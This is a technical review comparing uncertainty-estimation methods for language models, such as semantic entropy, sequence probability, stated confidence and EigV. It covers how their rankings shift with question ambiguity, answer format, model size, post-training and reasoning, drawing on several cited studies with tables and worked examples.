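Five models answered each question in one short sentence, and GPT-5 labelled the answers as right or wrong. An answer to a multi-answer question was right if everything it named was on the list. An answer to an unclear question was right only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The models almost never did either, so Goloburda and colleagues mixed the unclear questions with the single-answer ones to get a set with both right and wrong answers.

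They compared 16 methods by PRR, rejecting at most 75% of the answers. These are some of the averages over the five models:

| Method | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Single-answer and unclear | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CocoaMTE | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
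| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| DegMat | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

Sequence entropy is the average sequence score of the sampled answers. CocoaMTE multiplies the average entropy per token by the disagreement between samples. Semantic Density measures how much of the probability lies close in meaning to the model's answer:

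density = (p + Σ k × pₛ) / (p + Σ pₛ)

Here p is the length-normalised probability of the answer, pₛ is the length-normalised probability of each distinct sample, and k ranges from 0 for a sample that contradicts the answer to 1 for one that means the same. If the answer has a probability of 0.8, and a rewording of it and a contradictory sample each have 0.6, the density is (0.8 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.70. A higher density means lower uncertainty.

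Semantic Density falls from first place on single-answer questions to eleventh on multi-answer ones, and stated confidence falls from second to last. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.19. It would be 0.46 without these two methods, so they account for much of the disagreement.

Semantic entropy ranks first on average on multi-answer questions, but this is weak evidence that it is the best method for them. Its average is only 0.004 above that of sequence entropy, and it doesn't rank first on any of the five models, each of which has a different top method. There is stronger evidence that stated confidence does poorly, since it ranks last on three models and second to last on a fourth, although it ranks second on GPT-4.1.

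### Do several answers raise the scores and unclear questions lower them?

Goloburda and colleagues argue that questions with several right answers and unclear questions cause opposite failures. If a question has N equally good answers, a well-informed model gives each a probability of 1/N, so the sequence score of any one of them is log N, which is 0.69 for two answers and 3.00 for twenty. Its samples will also disagree because several answers are correct. Both sequence scores and sampling-based methods therefore assign high uncertainty to right answers, as if the model didn't know them. When a question is unclear, the model often answers under only one interpretation, so its samples agree and the uncertainty estimate is too low.

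A rise in uncertainty scores lowers the PRR only if it changes the order of the answers, so raising every score by the same amount would have no effect. The PRR can fall when questions differ in how many good answers they have, because a right answer to a question with twenty good answers can get a higher uncertainty score than a wrong answer to a question with two.

The results for individual models also fit the account less well than the averages do:

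| Model | Accuracy, single to multi | Semantic entropy, single to multi | Stated confidence, single to multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% to 76.3% | 0.611 to 0.640 | 0.427 to 0.201 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.0% to 76.6% | 0.605 to 0.484 | 0.437 to 0.338 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.7% to 70.5% | 0.533 to 0.530 | 0.572 to 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.5% to 84.6% | 0.743 to 0.237 | 0.764 to 0.076 |
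| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% to 91.8% | 0.454 to 0.252 | 0.855 to 0.295 |

Nearly 90% of semantic entropy's average drop in performance comes from Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The method improves slightly on Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changes on Qwen. If having several right answers were enough to make it less effective, its performance should have dropped on all five models.

Another possible cause is grading error. Accepting more answers should make a question easier, and the three smaller models did get more answers right, but the two strongest got fewer. The lists of accepted answers may be incomplete, which would lead the judge to reject some right answers that a well-informed model is more likely to give. Llama-3.3-70B had 83 answers marked wrong. If half of those marks were mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty scores, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as about 0.68. A human annotator agreed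 with 99.3% of the judge's labels on multi-answer questions, but followed the same grading guidelines and so may not have caught answers missing from the lists. Another explanation for the accuracy pattern is that the single-answer versions contain extra clues, which may help strong models most. The study can't separate the two explanations.

The claim about unclear questions holds only when they are compared with wrong answers. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, so its mixed set had 511 right answers, 28 wrong ones and 539 answers to unclear questions, which also counted as failures. Sequence probability still had a PRR of 0.424 on this set. Unclear questions made up 95% of the failures, so it must usually have given them higher uncertainty than the right answers. In Goloburda and colleagues' score distributions for Gemma, unclear questions score lower than wrong answers, so the scores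 respond to missing information, but too weakly.

Stated confidence was the best method on this mixed set with Qwen (0.528) and Llama-3.3-70B (0.530), but one of the worst with GPT-4.1 (0.305).

### When any interpretation counts

A study can also accept an answer that is right under at least one reasonable interpretation of the question. For example, AmbigQA, a dataset of real search questions, includes both "dyslexia" and "anagram" among the reference answers to the question of what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word.

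Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, compared six methods on AmbigQA and on TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly clear. These are the PRRs of five of them with Qwen3-14B:

| Method | TriviaQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic energy | 0.754 | 0.392 |
| CoCoA | 0.753 | 0.538 |
| Sequence probability | 0.738 | 0.483 |
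| SAR | 0.735 | 0.525 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.421 |

Semantic energy groups samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but weights the groups using the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. It ranks first by a small margin on TriviaQA but last of these five on AmbigQA.

Ambiguity may not be the whole reason, since AmbigQA is also much harder. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the role of ambiguity by training separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. When they used the datasets' ambiguity labels to choose between the predictors, semantic entropy's PRR rose modestly, from 0.421 to 0.471 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.673 on TriviaQA.

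A model's prediction of whether the question was ambiguous helped more than the labels did, raising the two figures to 0.513 and 0.759. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the prediction probably also contains other information about errors, because for a method called mutual information it raised the PRR on TriviaQA from 0.204 to 0.568, while the labels lowered it to 0.196. The larger gains therefore shouldn't be used to measure how much harm ambiguity does.

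### Why variation can't identify its own cause

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a mathematical explanation of why the fire triangle and the film director get the same scores. Let p be the model's probabilities for the possible meanings and p* the true distribution of answers. Then

cross-entropy(p*, p) = entropy(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The entropy of p* represents aleatoric uncertainty, the variation inherent in the question. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p* × log(p*/p), represents epistemic uncertainty, which better knowledge would remove. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

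If a question has one right answer, the entropy of p* is zero and the divergence is −log p(right answer). Tomov and colleagues prove two results for this case:

- High entropy in the model's answers implies a high divergence, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much to the right answer. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.50 means that neither has a probability above 0.80, so the divergence is at least −log 0.80 = 0.22.
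- Low entropy usually implies a low divergence if the model is accurate on average. At an entropy of 0.325 or less, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.90. If that answer is wrong, the divergence is at least −log 0.10 = 2.30, and a model with a low average loss can't make many mistakes that large. If its average loss is 0.30 and 60% of its predictions are this confident, at least 78% of those predictions have a divergence of 0.11 or less.

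Neither guarantee holds when several answers can be right. For any p, the true distribution might equal p, making the divergence zero, or it might put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p. With K possible answers, that answer has a probability of at most 1/K under p, so the divergence is at least log K. In the fire triangle example, the divergence is zero if the true distribution matches p, but 1.24 if only "oxygen" is right. No formula that uses only p can distinguish these cases.

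To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated true answer distributions for questions from MAQA and AmbigQA by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. Their counts for the fire triangle were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. They then measured how often each method put two questions in the right order of divergence, where 0.5 is chance. These are some results for Llama-3.1-8B:

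| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Sequence probability | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The probe is a simple model trained to use hidden states to predict the divergence. It did worst of seven methods on TriviaQA for five of the six language models tested, but came first or tied for first on MAQA for all six. Even so, its highest score on MAQA was only 0.65.

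These near-chance results are compatible with the PRRs of around 0.4 that Goloburda and colleagues found on multi-answer questions, because the two studies test the uncertainty estimates against different targets. Someone who wants one part of the fire triangle only needs a correct answer, and the model can give one even if its probabilities don't match the frequencies in Wikipedia. Errors in the estimated distributions could also push the MAQA results towards 0.5, although Tomov and colleagues report that their findings held when they randomly altered the estimates.

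### Multiple choice and grading

The best method also depends on the answer format. In a multiple-choice test, the simplest token-probability method uses the probability of the chosen option letter. This avoids having to account for different wordings of the same answer, but it works only if the model is about to write a letter.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) measured the total probability that models put on the letters A to D under four prompts. With detailed instructions, instruction-tuned models put 99% of their probability on the letters, while base models, which have had no such tuning, put 24%. With a bare list of examples, instruction-tuned models put 36% on the letters and base models put 59%.

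Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the four answer letters probabilities of 0.18, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, with the other 0.64 on words such as "The". The raw confidence in the first option is 0.18, but its share of the letters' total probability is 0.50. If that total varies between questions, the raw confidence partly measures how well the prompt elicited a letter. Müller and colleagues found that using the share gave more meaningful confidence scores.

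A second problem, which rescaling can't solve, is that after instruction tuning, most models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. P(True) is vulnerable to this too, because it reads the probability of option A in a true-or-false question. In several models, that probability was close to 1 for most answers.

Automatic grading also limits the output to a few labels, but the model may write out its reasons first. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on 14 grading tasks, with 14 models and three prompting strategies. The tasks covered essays, science and mathematics teaching, with grades from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Each model graded each student answer five times.

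The entropy of the five grades had the best average AUROC rank, 4.71 out of 14. Semantic entropy, computed by grouping the models' full responses by meaning, had the worst, 9.95. Methods that compare meanings often do better than simple counts on open questions, but in grading, differences between explanations can raise semantic entropy even when the grades mostly agree. Suppose the five grades are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, each with a differently worded explanation. The grade entropy is 0.50. If the entailment model treats all five explanations as different, semantic entropy is log 5 = 1.61, the same as if all five grades had been different.

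The two methods also came first and last on the three other metrics that Li, Yang and colleagues used, two of which accounted for how far off the grade was. Rankings varied more between grading tasks than between models or prompts. On two public datasets, however, methods that compared explanations beat those that counted grades when Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, did the grading. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's more coherent explanations.

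### Long answers

Semantic entropy was designed for answers that make one claim. Two long answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, so a single extra fact can separate them. Suppose each answer makes 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of appearing in the other answer. The chance that all 20 claims in one answer appear in the other is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Ten sampled answers could easily form ten groups, and the entropy would then be at its maximum of 2.30 whether or not the answers were reliable.

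One remedy is to split an answer into claims, score each one and combine the scores. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared sampling methods of this kind on five models and two datasets. Based on performance and the computation required, it recommends checking whether the sampled responses entail each claim. The comparison didn't include token-probability methods or methods that score the whole answer at once, so it can't show that splitting is always better.

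How claim scores are combined should match how the task defines failure. Suppose one answer has 19 claims at 0.95 confidence and one at 0.10, while another has 20 claims at 0.90. The averages are 0.91 and 0.90, which slightly favours the first answer. That is reasonable if the target is the share of supported claims. If one unsupported claim makes the whole answer a failure, as in RAGTruth, the lowest confidence is more informative, and it clearly favours the second answer.

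A product of token probabilities also shrinks as an answer gets longer. For 500 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the product is only 0.007. Müller and colleagues found that CCP, which multiplies a confidence for each token, fell close to zero on long answers and gave almost no information about whether they were correct.

Dividing by length keeps the score away from zero but can hide one doubtful step. If one of the 500 tokens has a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.99, the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls only from 0.990 to 0.988. An answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.985 would score lower, even though it has no doubtful step.

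### Mathematics and code

A long calculation can often be wrong even when each step looks safe. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the whole calculation has only a 67% chance, so about a third of the final answers will be wrong.

Final answers in mathematics are easy to compare. Müller and colleagues generated 685,000 long responses from 12 models, sampling ten for each prompt. The questions included school arithmetic, university science problems and multiple-choice science. For the multiple-choice questions, the models reasoned about each option separately and judged it correct or incorrect.

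The comparison covered CCP, P(True), stated confidence and answer frequency, which is the share of the ten samples that reach the same final answer. Answer frequency was the most reliable, and accuracy rose closely with agreement among the samples. P(True) had no meaningful relationship with correctness. Stated confidence was also mostly uninformative because the models kept returning a few high values, although it worked better for some models trained to reason before answering.

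Answer frequency avoids most of the trouble with long text because it compares only the final answers. Two solutions with different reasoning count as agreeing if both end in 42. Units and rounding make answers to the university problems harder to compare, so Müller and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to group them.

The benchmark evaluated calibration, mostly with plots of confidence against accuracy. If nearly all of a method's scores fall into the lowest bin, the plot can't show whether those scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Token-probability methods could therefore still be useful for mathematics. On school maths problems, sequence probability had the highest AUROC of the four methods Hobelsberger and colleagues tested.

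Tomov and colleagues point out that coding problems have many valid answers. Two correct programs may share few words, and a change as small as running a loop to n + 1 instead of n can make a program wrong. Entailment models compare the meaning of sentences, so they are poorly suited to either case. Grouping programs by their results on the same inputs would work better. Asking the model to check its answer may also help, as it did with Llama-3.2-3B in the OpenHalDet benchmark.

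### Which changes would remain with perfect labels

Two methods can swap ranks between tasks even if every label is right and the metric stays the same. Suppose a model gives its right answers a probability of 0.90 and its wrong ones 0.36 on single-answer questions. Sequence probability then has an AUROC of 1.00. If right and wrong answers all have a probability of 0.36 on questions with several right answers, the AUROC of sequence probability falls to 0.50. A self-report method with an AUROC of 0.80 on both tasks would rank below sequence probability on the first task and above it on the second.

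Actual self-report methods moved the other way in the tests by Goloburda and colleagues. With Qwen, stated confidence beat sequence probability by 0.572 to 0.539 on single-answer questions but lost by 0.400 to 0.550 on multi-answer ones. Qwen wrote all the answers and was more accurate on the multi-answer questions, so its results show no sign of the problem that may have affected the strongest models. This reversal is probably real, but the collapse of nearly every method on Llama-3.3-70B is less certain until someone checks the answers the judge rejected.

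The grading result is also likely to hold with better labels. Expert graders labeled the private datasets, with an additional grader settling disagreements, and grade entropy led on all four metrics.

Ranking reversals on unclear questions depend on what should count as success. A confident answer to an unclear question is a failure if the system should ask for clarification, but it may be a success if any reasonable interpretation is acceptable. Even with perfect labels, these two definitions of success would produce different rankings, each correct for its own purpose.

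Some format effects come from a particular formula and could disappear with a better one. Dividing by length stops token probabilities from vanishing, and a clearer prompt puts more probability on the option letters. Grouping long answers claim by claim should help semantic entropy. But no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can distinguish the fire triangle example from the film director example, even with perfect labels.

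## Why the best method depends on the model

The ranking of uncertainty methods can reverse from one model to another, even when the models answer the same questions. A model's size, its training and whether it reasons before answering all affect both its uncertainty scores and the mistakes those scores are meant to detect. None of the four main studies below tested a frontier model from 2026. Most of their evidence comes from open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and the clearest reversal comes from models with one to four billion.

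### Opposite rankings on the same questions

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They used Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, on which they ran only the methods that work from text alone. They tested 16 methods on answers written without reasoning, and the other five are designed for answers that include it. The seven metrics were AUROC, AUPRC, ECE, the Brier score, the risk-coverage area, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, and maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

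One of the leading methods was EigV, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of samples contains. It builds a graph with strong links between samples that entail one another, takes the eigenvalues λ of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix, and computes

EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

Samples that all agree score 1, samples that fall into three unrelated meanings score 3, and partial agreement gives values in between.

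These are some of the AUROCs on TriviaQA without reasoning:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Stated confidence | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.604 | 0.518 |
| EigV | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.815 | 0.836 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |

Sequence probability beats EigV by 0.09 on Qwen3-4B but loses to it by 0.20 on Llama-3.2-1B. The reported margins of error are all below 0.01, so noise doesn't explain the reversal.

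The Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families differ in their training data, their later training and how they word answers, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Size is easier to isolate, but it doesn't determine the best method on its own. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on Qwen3 raised the score of sequence probability by 0.17 and that of P(True) by 0.21, but that of EigV by only 0.06. Tripling the size of Llama 3.2 slightly lowered the scores of both sequence probability and P(True).

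EigV and DegMat, which Ou and colleagues call Deg, have the best average rank across the seven metrics on the Qwen and Llama models, and Ou and colleagues conclude that they are the best methods overall. That average excludes DeepSeek-V3, on which EigV had an AUROC of 0.573 on TriviaQA and 0.414 on HumanEval. On GSM8K, EigV scored 0.685, while BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's own judgement of its answer, scored 0.810. EigV and DegMat also have almost the same AUROC in every panel, so their joint lead should be counted as one finding, not two.

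Ecc, a method closely related to EigV and DegMat, had oddly low AUROCs, between 0.19 and 0.37, in every TriviaQA test on Qwen and Llama. These scores affect the lower part of the ranking. EigV and DegMat did very well on the same samples, so the most likely cause is a reversed sign in the code.

The self-report methods also seem to have scored a different set of answers than the other methods did. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, P(True) had a lower AUROC than sequence probability (0.375 against 0.473) but a far larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve (0.126 against 0.022). This is plausible only if the model answered more questions correctly in the P(True) test.

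### Changing one factor at a time

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. The models ranged from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, and the newest came out in early 2025. One prompt asked each model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge its wording if it was unsure. The same response then supplied three scores:

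- Token probability, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the token probabilities.
- Stated confidence, subtracted from 100%.
- Hedging, which a second model (Llama 4 Maverick) rated by reading the response for words such as "probably" and "might".

The most useful part of the study compares versions of the same Qwen3 models. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter size, with AUROC in the last three columns:

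| Version | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated confidence | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (pretraining only) | 59.3% | 0.595 | 0.624 | 0.706 |
| Post-trained | 63.2% | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| Post-trained, compressed | 61.5% | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| Post-trained, reasoning mode on | 82.9% | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.752 |

Post-training teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. It narrowed the gap between the methods here, but hedging still ranked first. Compression, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, left the ranking unchanged and usually changed the results by less than 5% across the sizes tested.

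In Qwen3, hedging had the highest AUROC at all eight model sizes with the reasoning mode off, but token probability had the highest at five of the eight with it on. This is the cleanest evidence that a change in the model can reverse a ranking, because the questions, labels and model family stayed the same. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on the uncertainty scores, because reasoning also raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, which changed the set of mistakes each method had to detect.

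Model size had a large effect too. For this comparison, Tao and colleagues added a sampling method that measures uncertainty as the share of ten extra answers that disagree with the first. The table gives AUROC for post-trained Qwen3 models without reasoning.

| Parameters | Hedging | Agreement between samples | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.763 | 0.628 | 0.526 | 0.570 |
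| 4 billion | 0.743 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.654 |
| 8 billion | 0.732 | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.572 |
| 14 billion | 0.723 | 0.768 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| 32 billion | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.689 | 0.688 |

Hedging leads agreement by 0.135 at the smallest model size and trails it by 0.112 at the largest. Part of its lead at the smallest size is an artefact. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions and that the judge gave these responses high uncertainty. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the method was partly detecting failures to follow instructions. Another problem is that the study dropped about 17% of responses on average because of extraction failures, and up to 5,000 of the 12,032 for Qwen3-0.6B.

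Tao and colleagues recommend hedging because it had the best average over all 80 models. But that average includes many small models whose stated confidence was barely useful. On Mistral-7B, for example, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.495, against 0.760 for hedging. Stated confidence did better than hedging on several of the strongest models. It led by 0.790 to 0.774 on Grok 3 and by 0.757 to 0.718 on DeepSeek's chat model, and the two methods tied at 0.748 on GPT-4.1. The overall average is therefore of little use to a developer working with a strong model.

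### Does self-report improve with capability?

Among Qwen3 models, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.526 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.712 at 8 billion, then levelled off. Ou and colleagues also found that stated confidence, P(True) and BSDetector did better on Qwen3 than on Llama 3.2, and better on the larger model within each family. They suggest that these methods depend on how well a model can reflect on its own output.

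A model can know more facts than another and still be worse at judging whether its own answers are right. The TriviaQA results imply that Llama-3.2-3B got about half the questions right and Qwen3-4B only about a third. Yet P(True) was at chance on the Llama model and was the best method in the table on Qwen. Checking an answer seems to be a separate ability that training can develop to different degrees. This would also explain why stated confidence did so much better on GPT-4.1 than on Llama-3.1-8B when Goloburda and colleagues tested single-answer questions.

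The wording of the prompt may also matter. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A P(True) prompt that attributes the answer to someone else could therefore give different scores.

### What post-training does to probabilities and samples

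Many researchers moved to self-report because post-training makes token probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which pretrained models had well-calibrated probabilities and post-training made the calibration significantly worse. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, one cause is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training for a high benchmark score rewards confident guessing.

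Post-training can worsen a method's calibration without lowering its AUROC, as it did for most of the Qwen3 models tested. Tao and colleagues published results for six model sizes with both a base and a post-trained version. The ECE of token probability got worse at all six sizes, although the paper's text reports an improvement. It rose from 0.435 to 0.540 at 1.7 billion parameters and from 0.270 to 0.292 at 14 billion. The AUROC of token probability rose at five sizes and fell by 0.005 at the other. Post-training made these models overconfident but usually made their probabilities better at ordering answers. Token probability would therefore look worse after post-training in a study that ranks methods by ECE, but usually better in one that uses AUROC.

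Sampling methods face a different risk, which is that post-training leaves too little variety between the samples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training by reinforcement learning as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution, because a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the new model close to the old one. With such a penalty, the best possible new model has

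new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.60 and another 0.40. If the first earns a reward that is higher by 1 and β is 0.25, the odds in its favour are multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, and its probability rises to 0.988. Ten samples from the base model would all agree only 0.6% of the time. Ten from the new model would agree 89% of the time. If the reward favoured the first answer for its confident tone, the samples would agree just as often when that answer was wrong.

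In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured this narrowing on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers per question and grouped them by the word pairs they shared. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% with the post-trained version. Sampling methods give the same score to every question whose answers all fall into one group, so their AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. In a larger test, the average entropy per token still had an AUROC of 0.603 on such questions, slightly better than chance.

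A second test followed one model built from Mistral-7B through its training. The share of questions with a single group was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Liu therefore attributes the narrowing to DPO. That fits this model, but its 4.0% is far below Qwen's 28.5%, and the test doesn't show which training stage caused Qwen's narrowing. Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose training also included DPO, had a share of only 0.5%. The training recipe matters more than whether it includes DPO.

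The results also don't show that post-training made sampling methods worse at finding errors. These methods depend on samples agreeing when the answer is right. Grouping samples by shared word pairs also measures how similar their wording is, and post-trained models may phrase the same answer more uniformly than base models do. On 200 of the questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.51 with post-trained models, but token entropy reached only 0.52 over the full set, so neither method was much use on these questions.

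Rewording the question may restore some of the missing variety in a model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that models trained on human feedback are particularly sensitive to how a prompt is worded, and that sampling answers to several paraphrases improved calibration. A model can therefore give the same answer ten times to one wording but change its answer when the question is paraphrased.

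### Errors that a model repeats

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling more answers doesn't reveal the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted these errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all meant the same thing as the first. On TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

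They then tested methods on each kind of error separately, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA:

| Method | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.912 | 0.445 |
| P(True) | 0.837 | 0.748 |
| Sequence probability | 0.715 | 0.536 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.947 | 0.863 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of repeated errors, since Tan and colleagues selected them because the samples agreed. In the other rows, sequence probability does little better than chance on repeated errors, while P(True) keeps most of its ability to detect errors. But P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on repeated errors across the four models tested, so it isn't always a good substitute.

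This gives a simple way for a ranking to reverse as models improve. AUROC is an average over pairs of wrong and right answers, so if a share s of the errors are repeated and the right answers are similar in both tests,

AUROC = s × (AUROC on repeated errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on errors that vary)

With the figures above, semantic entropy and P(True) perform equally well when s is about 0.20. If a model makes 900 errors that vary and 100 that it repeats, semantic entropy scores 0.87 and P(True) scores 0.83. If a stronger model makes only 150 errors that vary but the same 100 repeated ones, P(True) scores 0.80 and semantic entropy scores 0.73. The ranking reverses because the mix of errors has changed, even though each method is as good as before at finding each kind of error.

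Repeated errors could explain why EigV did so poorly on DeepSeek-V3. If a method can only tell whether samples agree or disagree, its AUROC is

0.5 + (share of wrong answers with disagreement − share of right answers with disagreement) / 2

An AUROC of 0.573 would then mean that disagreement was only about 15 percentage points more common on wrong answers than on right ones. However, Ou and colleagues didn't count repeated errors, and labelling mistakes would also pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

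Tao and colleagues found that agreement between samples became more useful as Qwen3 grew, which seems to suggest the opposite. The difference probably comes from the questions. MMLU-Pro includes many calculations, which can go wrong in a different way each time, and Qwen3-32B still got 30% of the exam wrong. TriviaQA and SciQ mostly test recall, where a model that has learned a false fact will keep repeating it. If so, sampling should remain useful for a strong model on problems that are hard for it and become less useful on facts it mostly knows. None of these studies tested that prediction directly.

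Repeated errors are mostly specific to each model. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model and trained a classifier on the hidden states of both models. Adding Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states raised the classifier's AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B's repeated SciQ errors from 0.825 to 0.879. Adding those of Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, still raised it to 0.845.

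### When the model reasons first

Ou and colleagues repeated their tests on the Qwen and Llama models with a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Sequence probability fell ten places in the overall ranking, while semantic entropy rose six. The new ranking also included five extra methods designed for reasoning, but they finished near the bottom, so their addition can't explain sequence probability's fall.

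The AUROCs on TriviaQA changed as follows:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.676 to 0.692 | 0.847 to 0.654 | 0.597 to 0.604 |
| P(True) | 0.650 to 0.635 | 0.858 to 0.695 | 0.487 to 0.493 |
| EigV | 0.699 to 0.844 | 0.757 to 0.882 | 0.836 to 0.856 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 to 0.806 | 0.753 to 0.862 | 0.814 to 0.827 |

On Qwen3-4B, the order of sequence probability and EigV reverses. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning varies in length and style, which makes scores based on token probabilities noisier. To see how length could have this effect, suppose two responses have 60 and 90 tokens of reasoning, and each reasoning token has a probability of 0.95. The reasoning adds 3.08 to one response's negative log-probability and 4.62 to the other's. If the short response gives its answer a probability of 0.50 and the long one gives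 its answer 0.95, the total scores are 3.77 and 4.67. Sequence probability therefore ranks the less certain answer as the more certain one, because its reasoning is shorter.

But noise can't be the main reason for the ten-place fall. The AUROC of sequence probability rose in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its rank fell partly because the sampling methods improved more, and partly because three of the seven metrics measure calibration or include it. The probability of a whole written solution is close to zero, so using it as a confidence gives a very high ECE. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B got about 83% of the GSM8K questions right, and sequence probability had an ECE of 0.82. A simple rescaling would remove most of that error without changing the AUROC.

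The gains that Ou and colleagues report for reasoning on GSM8K are also hard to interpret. Their three ranking metrics improved by 33% on average, but two of them, AUPRC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, rise when the model gets more answers right. The small models solved only a few percent of the problems without reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than better uncertainty estimates.

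The results for Qwen3-4B still conflict. In the tests by Ou and colleagues, reasoning lowered the AUROC of sequence probability from 0.847 to 0.654 on TriviaQA, but in those by Tao and colleagues, it raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.654 to 0.808 on MMLU-Pro. Dividing by length doesn't explain the difference, because the AUROC of perplexity, which is divided by length, also fell on TriviaQA, from 0.821 to 0.638. The comparisons differed, with Ou and colleagues going from a bare answer to a prompted explanation, and Tao and colleagues from a short explanation to the model's trained reasoning mode. The questions differed too, and reasoning helps more with a physics problem than with recalling a name.

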